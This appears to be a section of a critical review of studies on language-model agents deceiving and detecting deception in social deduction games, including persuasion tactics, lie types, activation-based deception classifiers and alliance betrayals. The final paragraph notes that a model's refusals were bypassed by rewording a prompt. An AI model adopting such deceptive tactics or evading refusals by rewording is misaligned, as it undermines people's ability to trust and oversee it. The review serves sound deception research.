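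Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models, but smaller and non-reasoning models were about as good at detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models were improving more at deception than at detection.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than their names suggest, because they depend only on who won. An impostor can win without fooling anyone, by killing when nobody is around or surviving until time runs out. The detection rating is also less sensitive to a model's skill than the deception rating. Models seem to have been mixed at random in each game, so a crewmate had four random teammates and an impostor had only one. A crewmate who is very good at spotting impostors will still lose often if its four teammates are poor at it, which would bunch the detection ratings together even if the models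 differed a lot in skill.

Mirakhor measured beliefs directly in 8,718 games with 21 models by asking agents, before and after each discussion, how likely each other player was to be an impostor. In games between different models, ratings based on crewmates' wins correlated at 0.81 with the accuracy of their suspicions. Ratings based on impostors' wins correlated at only 0.22 with how much discussions lowered crewmates' suspicion of them. Two other rating methods did no better. The 2025 "deception" rating is therefore probably best read as a rating for playing the impostor, which also involves a lot of killing and hiding.

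### Did any impostor fool the crew?

Mirakhor argues that impostors won without deceiving anyone. When each model played against copies of itself, suspicion of the impostor rose on average during meetings for all 21 models, by 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points.

That doesn't show that the lies failed. Suppose Ada is the impostor, and Ben thinks there is a 25% chance that she is. A witness accuses her, which raises his estimate to 70%, and her false alibi then lowers it to 50%. Mirakhor's measure counts this as a failure because Ben suspects Ada more than he did before the meeting, even though her lie lowered his estimate by 20 percentage points. If crewmates respond sensibly to evidence, any informative discussion will raise suspicion of the guilty player on average. A better test would compare meetings in which the impostor speaks with similar meetings in which it stays silent.

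The harness also made lying harder than usual. It checked claims about locations against verified records and could insert "LIE DETECTED" into the listeners' prompts.

Mirakhor describes detection, by contrast, as "solved". The detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of the crewmates' suspicions, so a perfect detective scores 1. But a crewmate who suspects everyone equally also gets a fairly high score. With two impostors among five other players, a suspicion of 40% for each gives 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76. The table compares this baseline, calculated from the number of players at the start, with the agents' average scores when each model played itself:

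| Crewmates and impostors | Score for equal suspicion | Agents' average score | Games won by impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 7% |
| 5 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 8% |
| 4 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 5 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 35% |

The chance baseline is approximate because some players may be dead by the time of a meeting. Still, crewmates seem to have done better than chance at finding a single impostor, but not at finding two.

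The two studies also differ on which skill improves with more capable models. Mirakhor found that larger open models were somewhat better at detection but not at deception, roughly the reverse of the 2025 result. Part of the reason may be that Mirakhor's harness offered every impostor three lies for each meeting: an alibi, a false charge against a crewmate, and a false story about where the victim was last alive. It also rejected statements in which impostors gave themselves away. This help probably narrowed the gap between good and bad liars.

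### Twenty-five ways to persuade

*Among Them* (Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues, Poznan University of Technology, 2025) looked at how agents argue, using 640 games played by eight models. Each game had four crewmates and one impostor. Gemini Flash 1.5 tagged the dialogue for 25 persuasion techniques drawn from psychology and rhetoric. It applied 23,571 tags, or about 37 per game. The agents used 22 of the techniques, although their prompts suggested none of them.

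| Rank by number of tags | Techniques |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Appeal to logic, shifting the burden of proof, appeal to credibility, distraction, suggesting how to vote, projection (accusing others of one's own faults) |
| 7–12 | Appeal to urgency, bandwagon effect, lying, deception, gaslighting, appeal to emotion |
| 13–22 | Vagueness, appeal to rules, minimisation, exploiting confirmation bias, feigning ignorance, appeal to relationships, denial without evidence, withholding information, exaggeration, information overload |
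| Never used | Self-deprecation, humour, sarcasm |

Many of these techniques are honest. Crewmates appealed to logic and credibility much more often than impostors did, while impostors relied more on distraction, projection and deception. The exact ranking is uncertain because the tagger's agreement with human annotators was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Players whose speech contained more persuasion tended to win less often (a correlation of −0.24). The persuasion may not have caused the losses, because players under suspicion have more to explain and everyone talks more in a long game.

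Some impostors gave themselves away. One began a statement with "As Dave the impostor, I'll craft a response that appears helpful", then claimed to have been making coffee. When the others noticed, he called it a "meta-discussion", and they voted him out. Impostors exposed themselves in 31 games, 23 of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but crewmates noticed in only eight. An impostor's survival can therefore depend as much on how closely the crewmates listen as on how well the impostor lies.

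Small differences in the rules also affect which impostors look skilful. GPT-4o spent 76% of its impostor rounds faking tasks, and its games often reached the round limit, which counts as a crew win in this framework. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's sandbox, the impostors win at the limit, so the same caution would have raised GPT-4o's deception rating.

### Vague answers or outright lies?

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026), Milkowski and Weninger reported that impostors seldom lied outright. They ran 1,100 games of four to eight players, with agents based on Llama 3.2. Gemini sorted the impostors' deceptive speech into falsification (a false statement), concealment (leaving out something relevant) and equivocation (vague or noncommittal language, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened"). On a sample of 50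 utterances, Gemini's labels matched those of human coders 86% of the time, and the two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

*Lies We Can See*, published later that year, used the same three categories for speech in MineAmongUs, a Minecraft version of the game, but its results were almost the reverse. The percentages below for this study come from adding up its published counts of verbal deception.

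| Type of deceptive speech | Milkowski and Weninger | *Lies We Can See* |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2.2% | 92% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 7% |
| Unclassified | 6.0% | – |

The definitions account for some of the gap. MineAmongUs limits equivocation to two narrow behaviours, such as conceding a small point as a defence, and counts hedged speech as concealment. But reclassifying all the hedged speech as equivocation would raise equivocation only to about 8%.

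Milkowski and Weninger's categories are a bigger problem, because the scheme they describe has none for honest speech. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had little to hide, so much of the 91% may be ordinary vagueness. Milkowski and Weninger also don't describe giving Gemini the movement logs, and without them a false alibi can look just like a true one. Their finding that agents prefer ambiguity to lies is weaker than the game allows, since its main advantage is that researchers can check the alibis.

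The models and prompts differed too. MineAmongUs used newer models for this part of the study, and half of its impostor configurations included deception tactics with worked examples, so some of those lies followed instructions.

None of the three types of deception reliably predicted who won in Milkowski and Weninger's games. Equivocation increased with the number of players voted out (correlation 0.56), which they interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so they contain more talk of every kind. Crews did better when discussions led to ejections, while the number and length of discussions made little difference.

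### Deceiving by movement

MineAmongUs also lets agents mislead one another without speaking. An impostor might pretend to work at a mission site, follow a crewmate who leaves alone, wait until nobody else is near, kill the crewmate and run away. It might then report the body to look innocent. Each agent controls its character by writing short programs, so one step can include the approach, the attack and the escape.

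The movement log alone doesn't show whether an impostor is stalking another player or just walking the same way, and following someone involves no false statement to check. The harness therefore has impostors write a private one-line reason for such actions, which gives a language-model judge some evidence of intent.

Two of the researchers studied 48 game logs and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 of them non-verbal. The judge then labelled 192 games run on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B. About 60% of the deceptive acts it found were non-verbal, including 2,194 faked missions and 1,803 cases of stalking. The verbal acts included 1,610 counter-accusations and 692 invented alibis.

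The acts most strongly associated with winning were killing when no witness was likely to see (a correlation of 0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Inventing an alibi had essentially no association (−0.02). The researchers conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to victory, but these figures don't isolate the value of stealth, because any kill helps the impostors by reducing the crew. Isolating it would require comparing careful kills with careless ones.

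Talk also had little chance to matter in these games. Crewmates won 105 of the 192, 98 by finishing missions and only seven by voting out both impostors.

A larger tournament had 1,152 games among 12 models. Gemini 3 Flash won 71% of its games as an impostor, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 67%, while Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B won 37% each. Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71), which suggests that deception and detection are not improving separately.

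The three best impostors faked missions 12.6 times per game on average, and the three worst 1.9 times. *Lies We Can See* attributes the success of the Gemini 3 models to camouflage and that of Kimi K2.5 to false statements. The explanation for Kimi is doubtful, because false statements made up 43.2% of its deceptive acts and 43.5% of Qwen3.5-9B's, and their shares of camouflage were also nearly equal, but Kimi won almost twice as often. When and how well an agent lies presumably matters more than its mix of tactics.

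The agents also needed help with the physical side of the game. Impostors with only a first-person view made no kills in ten games. For the main experiments, the researchers gave both sides a full map with the last known position of every player. The agents could then plan an ambush, but they were not yet navigating by sight.

### Reading a lie from the model's internal activity

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether a simple classifier could detect deception without comparing statements with the log. They recorded the internal activity in the middle layer of Phi-4, a 40-layer open model from Microsoft. They then trained a logistic regression, which gives each number in that activity a weight and adds up the results to estimate how likely the text is to be deceptive.

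One classifier, trained on a dataset that contrasted honest with dishonest responses but not on Among Us, scored an AUROC of 0.94 for detecting lies in the game and 0.99 for detecting deception. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

The classifier's impressive results may partly come from detecting the player's role. GPT-4o-mini rated each step for deception, and it almost never rated crewmates as lying, so its labels closely matched whether the player was an impostor. Recognising the role would therefore help greatly in predicting the labels. An impostor's prompt states its role, and traces of that remain in the model's activity even when the classifier examines only its speech. Comparing true and false statements by impostors alone would be a stronger test. The classifier also reacted to harmless uses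 of words such as "suspicion".

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into more interpretable features, to find a feature in Llama-3.3-70B associated with promoting honesty. It separated impostors from crewmates with a score of 0.97, but amplifying such features didn't give the researchers a way to stop deception. Impostors played as before when the amplification was slight, and strong amplification produced nonsense, such as the announcement "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY".

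*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) deals better with the problem of roles. The researchers trained classifiers on a much broader collection of true and false statements, including some from Among Us. One classifier could almost perfectly distinguish a model's lie about having a hidden goal from another model's honest denial in the same words.

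## Secret Hitler and Agent Island: alliances and votes

Werewolves, Among Us impostors and most of Avalon's evil players learn at the start who their partners are. Liberals in Secret Hitler have to work out whom to trust. Agent Island, a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, has no teams, so players form any alliances themselves.

### Telling an alliance from a coincidence

An alliance is repeated mutual support that requires the allies to give something up or that either of them could betray. Two agents can vote alike without being allies. If they run on similar models and hear the same speech, both may find it evasive and vote the same way independently. Flora and Mira committed most of the crimes in Emergence World's mixed town, but this similarity doesn't make them allies. An agreement isn't enough either, as the failed vote-buying in the same study showed.

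Votes are informative about an alliance when an agent has a reason to drop its partner. Suppose Ada has promised to support Ben. If she thinks Ben gave the worst speech of the round and still votes against someone else, she is supporting him against her own judgment of the speeches. If she thinks Carla gave the worst speech, a vote against Carla doesn't show whether the promise mattered. The most direct test would be to delete the promise from Ada's memory and replay her decision.

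### Secret Hitler: friendly talk and weak play

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) seated one language-model agent with four simple bots in five-player games of Secret Hitler. Each game had three liberals, one fascist and Hitler. In games of this size, the fascist and Hitler know each other's identities. The bots scored each player's reputation from −5 to 5, based on actions such as the policies the player enacted, and were more likely to cooperate with players who scored well. A language model wrote the bots' chat messages.

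Bauer introduced three measures:

- Role identification accuracy is the share of correct answers when the harness privately asks an agent, after each round, which role every other player has. "Unknown" counts as wrong.
- Deception retention rate measures how well a fascist or Hitler stays hidden. After each round, a judge guesses the agent's role. The agent scores 1 if the judge answers "liberal" or "unknown", 0.5 if the judge confuses fascist with Hitler, and 0 if the judge is right.
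- Game state impact rate is the average change in a score for which side is ahead, measured before and after the agent's turns in government. The score runs from −1 to 1 and combines the policies passed, the remaining cards, the president's powers, the liberals' knowledge of roles and the danger of Hitler being elected. A positive impact means that the agent helped its own side.

| Player | Roles identified | Wins as liberal | Wins as fascist | Wins as Hitler | "Yes" votes |
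|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.4% | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9% | 27.9% | 44.0% | 85.9% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 41.4% | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% | 66.4% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 44.3% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% | 63.5% |
| Humans | – | 44.8% | 57.7% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

Bauer gives 37.5% as chance accuracy for identifying roles, and only the two reasoning models (Qwen 3 and R1 Distill) beat it. Even this baseline is low. Two of a liberal's four fellow players are also liberals, so an agent that called everyone liberal would score 50%.

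The deception scores fell as the games went on, and the reasoning models did worst, partly because their private reasoning sometimes leaked into the chat. The judge was always Llama 3.3 70B, so the scores measure only what that model could detect, and it may have judged its own style differently from others. Every model helped its side when playing a liberal, with average impact scores of 0.029 to 0.091, and had little effect when playing a fascist. Bauer's abstract describes the fascist impact scores as consistently negative, but three of the five models had slightly positive scores in the ordinary fascist role.

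The agents did very well as Hitler. Bauer attributes this to Hitler doing best by passing for an especially agreeable liberal, since language models tend to be agreeable anyway. Most of the models were much worse at playing an ordinary fascist, who has to steer the government towards bad policies and explain them afterwards.

Bauer also had models replay decisions from near the end of games between human experts. A rule-based player voted as the human had in up to 86.7% of cases, compared with about 60% for Llama 3.3 70B and 54% for random voting. Under its crude rules, liberals always voted "yes", and fascists voted "no" unless one of them was in the proposed government. These rules may have suited the sample, because most games end just after the players approve a government. The rule-based player had no such advantage when choosing a chancellor. It picked someone from the same party as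 the human's choice 51.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% for Llama.

Human games lasted 12.9 rounds on average, while the agents' games averaged 7.6 to 8.4. Bauer attributes the difference to how readily the agents approved governments. That probably contributed, but the two sets of games are not closely comparable, because most of the human games had seven players and none had bots.

Asking for more reasoning didn't close the gap between what the model said and how it played. When Bauer prompted Llama 3.3 70B to think step by step before acting, its win rate as a fascist fell from 55% to 32%. But each version played only a little over 100 games with random roles, so the model may have been the fascist in only about 20 of them, and the drop could be due to chance.

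"Alliance building" was the second most common persuasion technique in Llama's messages, with 1,041 uses, and fascists used it more than 2.5 times per game. These labels are rough, since the models Bauer tested as annotators agreed poorly with humans on a similar task. More importantly, the bots' opinions depended on what players did, so friendly messages had little chance of winning them over. An agent's own votes are also weak evidence of its alliances. Gemma 3 12B approved 99% of governments in the first three rounds, so we can infer almost nothing about whom it supported from its "yes" to a particular player.

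Bauer tested only open models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may well play better. ParliamentBench, a benchmark that Bauer and five colleagues published in July 2026, builds on the framework and the three measures.

### Agent Island: seven players and a jury

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, set up a game at Stanford in which talking and voting are the only moves. Seven agents on different models play under random four-letter names. Each of the first five rounds has four steps:

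1. Each player picks another for a private conversation.
2. Each player gives a speech to the whole group about why it should stay.
3. Everyone votes in secret to remove one player and gives a reason. The harness breaks ties at random.
4. All players, including those already out, update their memories.

The last two players then make a final speech, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner. Voting out a partner can therefore backfire, because a player may need that partner's vote later. The harness requires the private conversations, but pacts are not part of the rules. The agents presumably learned about pacts from descriptions of *Survivor*, where they are a standard strategy.

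Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and estimated a skill score for each from who won against whom, using a statistical method called Bayesian Plackett–Luce. A model's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all seven players' scores. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex at 2.86. Against six opponents with scores of 1, GPT-5.5 would be expected to win 5.64 / (5.64 + 6), or 48%, of its games, while seven equal players would each win 14%. It won 68 of the 152 games it played. The ranking doesn't show how much of this success came from alliances, since a model could also win by giving good speeches or by seeming harmless.

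Murphy also examined whether jurors favour finalists from the company that built them, using games whose two finalists came from different companies. After adjusting for the overall popularity of each company's finalists, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, but only OpenAI's was statistically distinguishable from zero.

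The harness hides which model each player runs on, so this is unlikely to be deliberate loyalty. Jurors may simply prefer speeches that resemble what they would have written. Models from the same company may also get on better in private conversations, which would give them a reason to support each other. In the first case, jurors would be voting alike without an alliance, which could easily mislead someone who looked only at the votes.

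### A pact from offer to betrayal

Murphy publishes excerpts from one game, with the models' identities removed. Before the first vote, ZJLW privately asked XTFR to "ally up". XTFR suggested that they spare each other that round and both vote against whoever gave the weakest speech, and ZJLW agreed. In round 3 they renewed the promise, with an exception for evasive or chaotic behaviour. XTFR had a similar agreement with a third player, PXBB.

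The table shows the votes of these three players, mostly as they reported them in their speeches:

| Round | XTFR voted against | ZJLW voted against | PXBB voted against | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WGWF | WGWF | FDDZ | WGWF |
| 2 | QSZX | HQKM | QSZX | HQKM |
| 3 | QSZX | QSZX | QSZX | QSZX |
| 4 | FDDZ | not published | FDDZ | FDDZ |
| 5 | ZJLW | not published | ZJLW | ZJLW |

In round 5, only XTFR, ZJLW and PXBB were left. XTFR had made promises to both of the others and had to vote against one of them. It voted against ZJLW, its first partner. It then presented this decision to the jury as a strength, calling it "rule-first, not loyalty-first". PXBB won the final.

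The betrayal may have lost XTFR the game. If ZJLW kept its side of the pact in round 5, it voted against PXBB, the eventual winner, and XTFR could have removed PXBB by doing the same. Instead, XTFR faced PXBB in front of a jury that included ZJLW. The excerpts don't include the jury's votes, so it is unclear whether ZJLW voted against XTFR because of the betrayal.

### Did the promises change any votes?

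There is no clear sign that the pact between XTFR and ZJLW changed a vote before it broke. They spared each other for three rounds, but two players voting at random would often do that too. With seven, six and then five players left, the chance is

(5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4)² = 25%

In round 3, both explained their votes against QSZX by criticising its speech, and XTFR had already voted against QSZX in round 2. ZJLW mentioned honouring the pact but had another target anyway.

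FDDZ provides better evidence. It had a pact with QSZX from round 1, and in round 3 it wrote that it "can't vote for them". It then voted against ZJLW, which it thought was holding together the group that threatened QSZX. FDDZ gave these reasons before naming its choice, while the other four players named theirs first, so FDDZ is slightly less likely to have been justifying a choice it had already made.

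The same pact may have saved QSZX in round 2. QSZX said it had received three of the six votes, yet HQKM was eliminated, so the vote must have been tied three to three. From what the other players reported, FDDZ must have voted against HQKM. If FDDZ had voted against QSZX instead, QSZX would have been eliminated. But the excerpts don't include FDDZ's reasons, and it may have wanted HQKM gone regardless of the pact.

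A promise probably changed one of QSZX's own votes. In round 3, it accused XTFR and PXBB of using the same phrases to hide a voting bloc. It had nearly the same evidence against both, but it voted against XTFR and explained that it and PXBB had agreed not to vote against each other that round. PXBB voted against QSZX anyway, breaking the agreement as QSZX described it, and went on to win.

QSZX was also right about the coordination. PXBB had said in its speech that it and XTFR had agreed to treat it as a warning sign when a player dwells on who has disclosed which partnership. This rule penalises anyone who exposes an alliance. XTFR and PXBB voted the same way in rounds 2 to 5, and when XTFR's promises conflicted, it spared PXBB. They are the strongest candidates for a lasting alliance in this game. They could also be two similar models with similar tastes, since XTFR said it had voted against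 ZJLW only because ZJLW's last speech was slightly weaker.

Part of the trouble may be that agents disagree about what a promise means. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents' private plans, public announcements and actions in six repeated games. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, and models that treated them differently had different payoffs from the first round on. Agents that broke their word had usually planned to do so. Where deception was most common, over 90% of broken announcements were planned. But the same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another, so a broken pact in Agent Island is weak evidence about a model's general character.

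*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes more controlled games in which researchers assign the public announcements, so every model gets the same opportunities to break one. This makes models easier to compare, but an agent may treat a promise as less binding when someone else made it in the agent's name. Murphy's released logs contain promises that the agents chose to make, along with the votes that followed. Researchers could use these logs to compare how often agents vote against players they promised to spare with how often they vote against players they promised nothing. The comparison would also need to account for how convincing each player's speech was.

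## How well the agents lie and detect lies, compared with people

Several researchers have concluded that language models lie well but are bad at spotting lies. One source is *The Traitors*, a 2025 simulation of agents with lasting memories, which tested three models with ten runs each. GPT-4o deceived others more successfully than the weaker models, but was also unusually easy to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso drew a similar conclusion from their Among Us ratings, but Mirakhor concluded nearly the opposite.

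Claims about how well agents lie or detect lies are hard to test when copies of one model play each other, because a successful lie could be due to good lying or poor detection. Separating the two requires an outside standard, such as the truth of each statement or the performance of people.

### Who decides what counts as a lie

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure lying and detection separately by labelling every public statement in 100 games of Werewolf. Each game had four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. After each statement, the harness privately prompted the speaker to label it honest or deceptive and, if deceptive, to choose one of four types. Every other player also judged the statement and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The speaker's own label counts as the truth because no outside judge took part.

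In Emergence World, researchers could check an agent's claim to be poor against a credit ledger. Agarwal and colleagues had only the agents' own labels for which of their statements were deceptive, and the agents seem to have used those labels loosely. Werewolves marked 76% of their statements as deceptive, but villagers, who have almost nothing to hide, marked 71%. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions, which few people would call lying.

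The published rates of lying also disagree. The paper's abstract reports that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, across 7,320 statements. The breakdown by role, with its 76%, covers only 324 statements, which is about ten games' worth at the reported average of 32.4 per game. A third breakdown, by type, covers 710 statements, 40% of them deceptive:

| Speaker's label | Meaning | Statements | Listeners who called it deceptive |
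|---|---|---|---|
| None | Honest | 426 | 51.4% |
| Omission | Leaves out something relevant | 129 | 57.5% |
| Distortion | Exaggerates or reframes something true | 76 | 35.5% |
| Misdirection | Draws attention elsewhere | 51 | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | Invents something false | 28 | 40.1% |

By these figures, listeners flagged fabrications less often than honest statements. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that listeners tend to catch fabrications and miss omissions, but the table shows the reverse. The sample of 28 fabrications is too small to support either conclusion. The paper also doesn't name the model behind the agents, so we can't relate the results to a level of capability.

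### Why accuracy misleads

Agarwal and colleagues report that listeners judged 52% of statements correctly and that 71–73% of their accusations were right. Neither figure means much without the share of statements that were deceptive. The paper's counts, which give slightly higher figures of 57% and 77%, include 1,228 judgments of deceptive statements and 483 of honest ones. "Deceptive" was therefore the correct answer 72% of the time, and accusations made at random would have been right equally often.

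The listeners caught 57% of the deceptive statements and wrongly flagged 44% of the honest ones. The gap between these rates is a better measure of their skill than accuracy is, and it was only 13 percentage points. The next table shows how accuracy would change if the listeners kept the same rates but only one statement in ten was deceptive.

| Listener | Accuracy with 72% deceptive | Accuracy with 10% deceptive |
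|---|---|---|
| WOLF's listeners | 57% | 56% |
| Distrusts every statement | 72% | 10% |
| Believes every statement | 28% | 90% |

If only 10% of statements were lies, a listener who believed everything would be 90% accurate. With the same skill as before, WOLF's listeners would be right in only 13% of their accusations, down from 77%. A comparison of models with people therefore needs to give both groups the same share of lies or report both rates.

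### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared agents with people directly. They ran 35 games of Mafia among copies of GPT-4o, with two mafia members, eight bystanders and no special roles. The agents could choose at each step whether to send a message or wait, as people do in a group chat, and had no fixed turns. The human games came from an existing dataset of 44 games between players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Kao and colleagues used 28 of them and dropped the rest because players hadn't voted or had technical problems.

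GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript up to a given day, without the roles of eliminated players, and named the two players it suspected. The table shows how often at least one guess was right, with the number of transcripts in brackets. Kao and colleagues treat a low rate as a sign of good deception.

| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (35) | 46% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) |
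| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) |
| All transcripts | 52% (111) | 59% (87) |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Both guesses were right in 8% of the model transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people. They describe the result as consistent across days, but it reverses on day 4.

The evidence is weak even without the reversal. The overall gap in the table is about six points, and its standard error would be about seven points if the transcripts were independent, but one game supplies up to four of them. Random guessing also does slightly better on the human games because they had fewer players on average, and this accounts for about two and a half points of the gap.

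A model game also contained nearly 70 times as much text as a human one. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, and the human players' averaged six. Kao and colleagues argue that GPT-4-Turbo coped with the extra length, because it did better as the transcripts grew. But later days also add votes and deaths, which would help even a model that struggled with the length.

Even a larger gap wouldn't prove that the models were better liars. GPT-4-Turbo had to tell the mafia from the bystanders, so its success depended on how both groups talked. If all ten players posted the same polite paragraph every day, it could only guess, yet nobody would have been deceived. Ten copies of GPT-4o probably talk more alike than ten strangers do. Kao and colleagues also define everything a mafia member says as a lie, even if it is true. If GPT-4-Turbo often misses the mafia, reading the transcript is an unreliable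 way to find them, but the players may not have believed anything false.

### Playing against people

Human opponents can question a suspect and compare stories, which a reader of transcripts can't do. In *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, people played Avalon online in three randomly assigned conditions that varied the number of AI agents on the evil team. Evil teams with AI agents did far worse than all-human ones, and teams of one human and one agent did worst.

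This seems to contradict Kao and colleagues, but their GPT-4o mafia members had to blend in with other copies of GPT-4o and avoid detection by GPT-4-Turbo, whereas the agents in the thesis had to blend in with people and persuade them. A style that goes unnoticed among models may stand out among people, who might distrust a player that writes long, tidy paragraphs whatever its role. The poor results of the mixed teams also suggest that lying wasn't the only difficulty, since evil players have to coordinate, and a person and a model may misread each other's plans. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by seating a single model among human players and giving the transcripts to the same detector.

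How well models lie compared with people can depend heavily on who or what judges the lies. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), a language model and human participants rewrote lies to get them past an automated lie detector. The model succeeded 90.6% of the time and the humans 52.7%. The model made larger changes to the text, which probably removed more of the features the detector relied on. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the model would fool a person.

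Direct tests on people are still uncommon. *RogueAI* (2026), which presents a game in which one person interrogates two models, points out that studies of social deduction games mostly measure how well models deceive each other.

### What skilled players would have done

A win also depends on an agent's teammates, so Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, compared individual choices instead. They used more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show with 48 players. For decisive moments in these games, they gave models the information that was public at that point and a question with nine options. The correct answer was what the winning side's most valuable player did.

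In one example of subtle human play, Player 7, a werewolf posing as a guard, argues that if he were a wolf, his partners could give themselves up now and his side would already have won. He presents this to the village as an argument for his innocence, but it also serves as an instruction to his partner. He also points out the two players the wolves most need to kill.

On average, the 15 models' answers matched the human player's choice in 62% of questions about persuasive statements, 46% of those about deception and 44% of those about other players' roles. Guessing would give 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 88%, 70% and 62%. The models were much better at choosing what to say than at identifying other players' roles, which supports the common claim better than WOLF's results do.

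The support is limited, though. The deception questions cover both detecting other players' lies and keeping up one's own, so they can't separate the two skills. No people took the test, and another good player might have chosen differently. Song and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions and wrong answers, which may have helped it come first. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

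Some models may make these mistakes partly because a claim's wording, as well as its content, affects their judgment. When Song and colleagues replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by about 7% at voting and identifying opponents, while GPT-5 improved by only about 1%.

### Verbal cues in Chinese Werewolf games

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) looked for verbal cues in 150 Chinese Werewolf games played by 12 models. They compared 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, leaving out special roles such as the seer, whose duties require their own vocabulary. They didn't check whether any statement was true, so the cues are signs of playing a wolf, not necessarily of lying.

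Wolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and also more expressing uncertainty. They referred more to themselves and to others, and their language was less aggressive. All the differences were small. The clearest was in emotional emphasis, where a random wolf statement would score higher than a random villager statement about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. That difference vanished without the word *tai* ("too"), which was used more to argue than to express emotion, as in "too much of a coincidence".

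Three human raters who didn't know the roles found clearer signs in a sample of 392 statements. On a scale from 0 to 3, wolves scored 0.42 points higher for over-explaining and 0.32 points higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy.

Cui and colleagues also had five language models guess a speaker's side from a single statement, after seeing two labelled examples from each side by the same model. They were right 61–70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Without examples, GPT-oss recognised only 15% of the wolves, because it took nearly everyone for a villager, but with two per side it recognised 41%. The study of rewritten lies describes this tendency as a truth bias, which models pick up from human language. Some of the reported weakness at detecting lies may therefore come from this bias, which a few examples can partly correct.

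The wolf statements that GPT-oss missed were more aggressive than those it caught, but winning wolves were less aggressive than losing ones. So the wolves that fooled this judge were not necessarily playing well, which is another reason to be cautious about the Mafia comparison.

The cues carried over poorly between models. A simple word-based classifier trained on one model's statements got 95.9% of those same statements right, but only 52.7% of other models' statements, which is close to guessing. The first figure is inflated because the classifier was tested on its training data, but the second still suggests that it mostly learned wording specific to one model.

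Similar classifiers separated the whole wolf side from the whole village side with 85.7% accuracy. They separated the village's special roles from ordinary villagers even more accurately (89.8%), although neither group included a wolf. As with the internal-activity classifiers in Among Us, high accuracy may just mean that the classifier detects the player's role.

A model's assigned role can change how it talks, even when the preceding discussion is identical. Cui and colleagues took 200 moments from the games and had six models write a statement for each, once as a villager and once as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The wolf statements contained more words expressing certainty.

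### A detector trained on scripted lies

*AVCORP*, also from November 2026, presents a corpus of 250 Avalon games that no agents played. The researchers fixed the roles and mission results in advance and gave each speaker a skill level and one of 37 tactics, ranging from sharing evidence to gaslighting. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote nearly all the lines to match. Almost every deception in the corpus was therefore instructed, including the choice of tactic.

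They used 225 games to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the two evil players among four candidates. The other 25 games served as a test:

| Detector | Games with exactly the two evil players named |
|---|---|
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, same prompt | 12 |
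| Random guessing | About 4 |

These scores don't fit a general claim that models detect lies badly, though no people read the same games for comparison. The scores also depend on whether a model answers at all. Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue in 16 of the 25 games, which would have made it look like a poor detector, but it answered in all 25 after the researchers changed phrases such as "reasoning trace" to "report".

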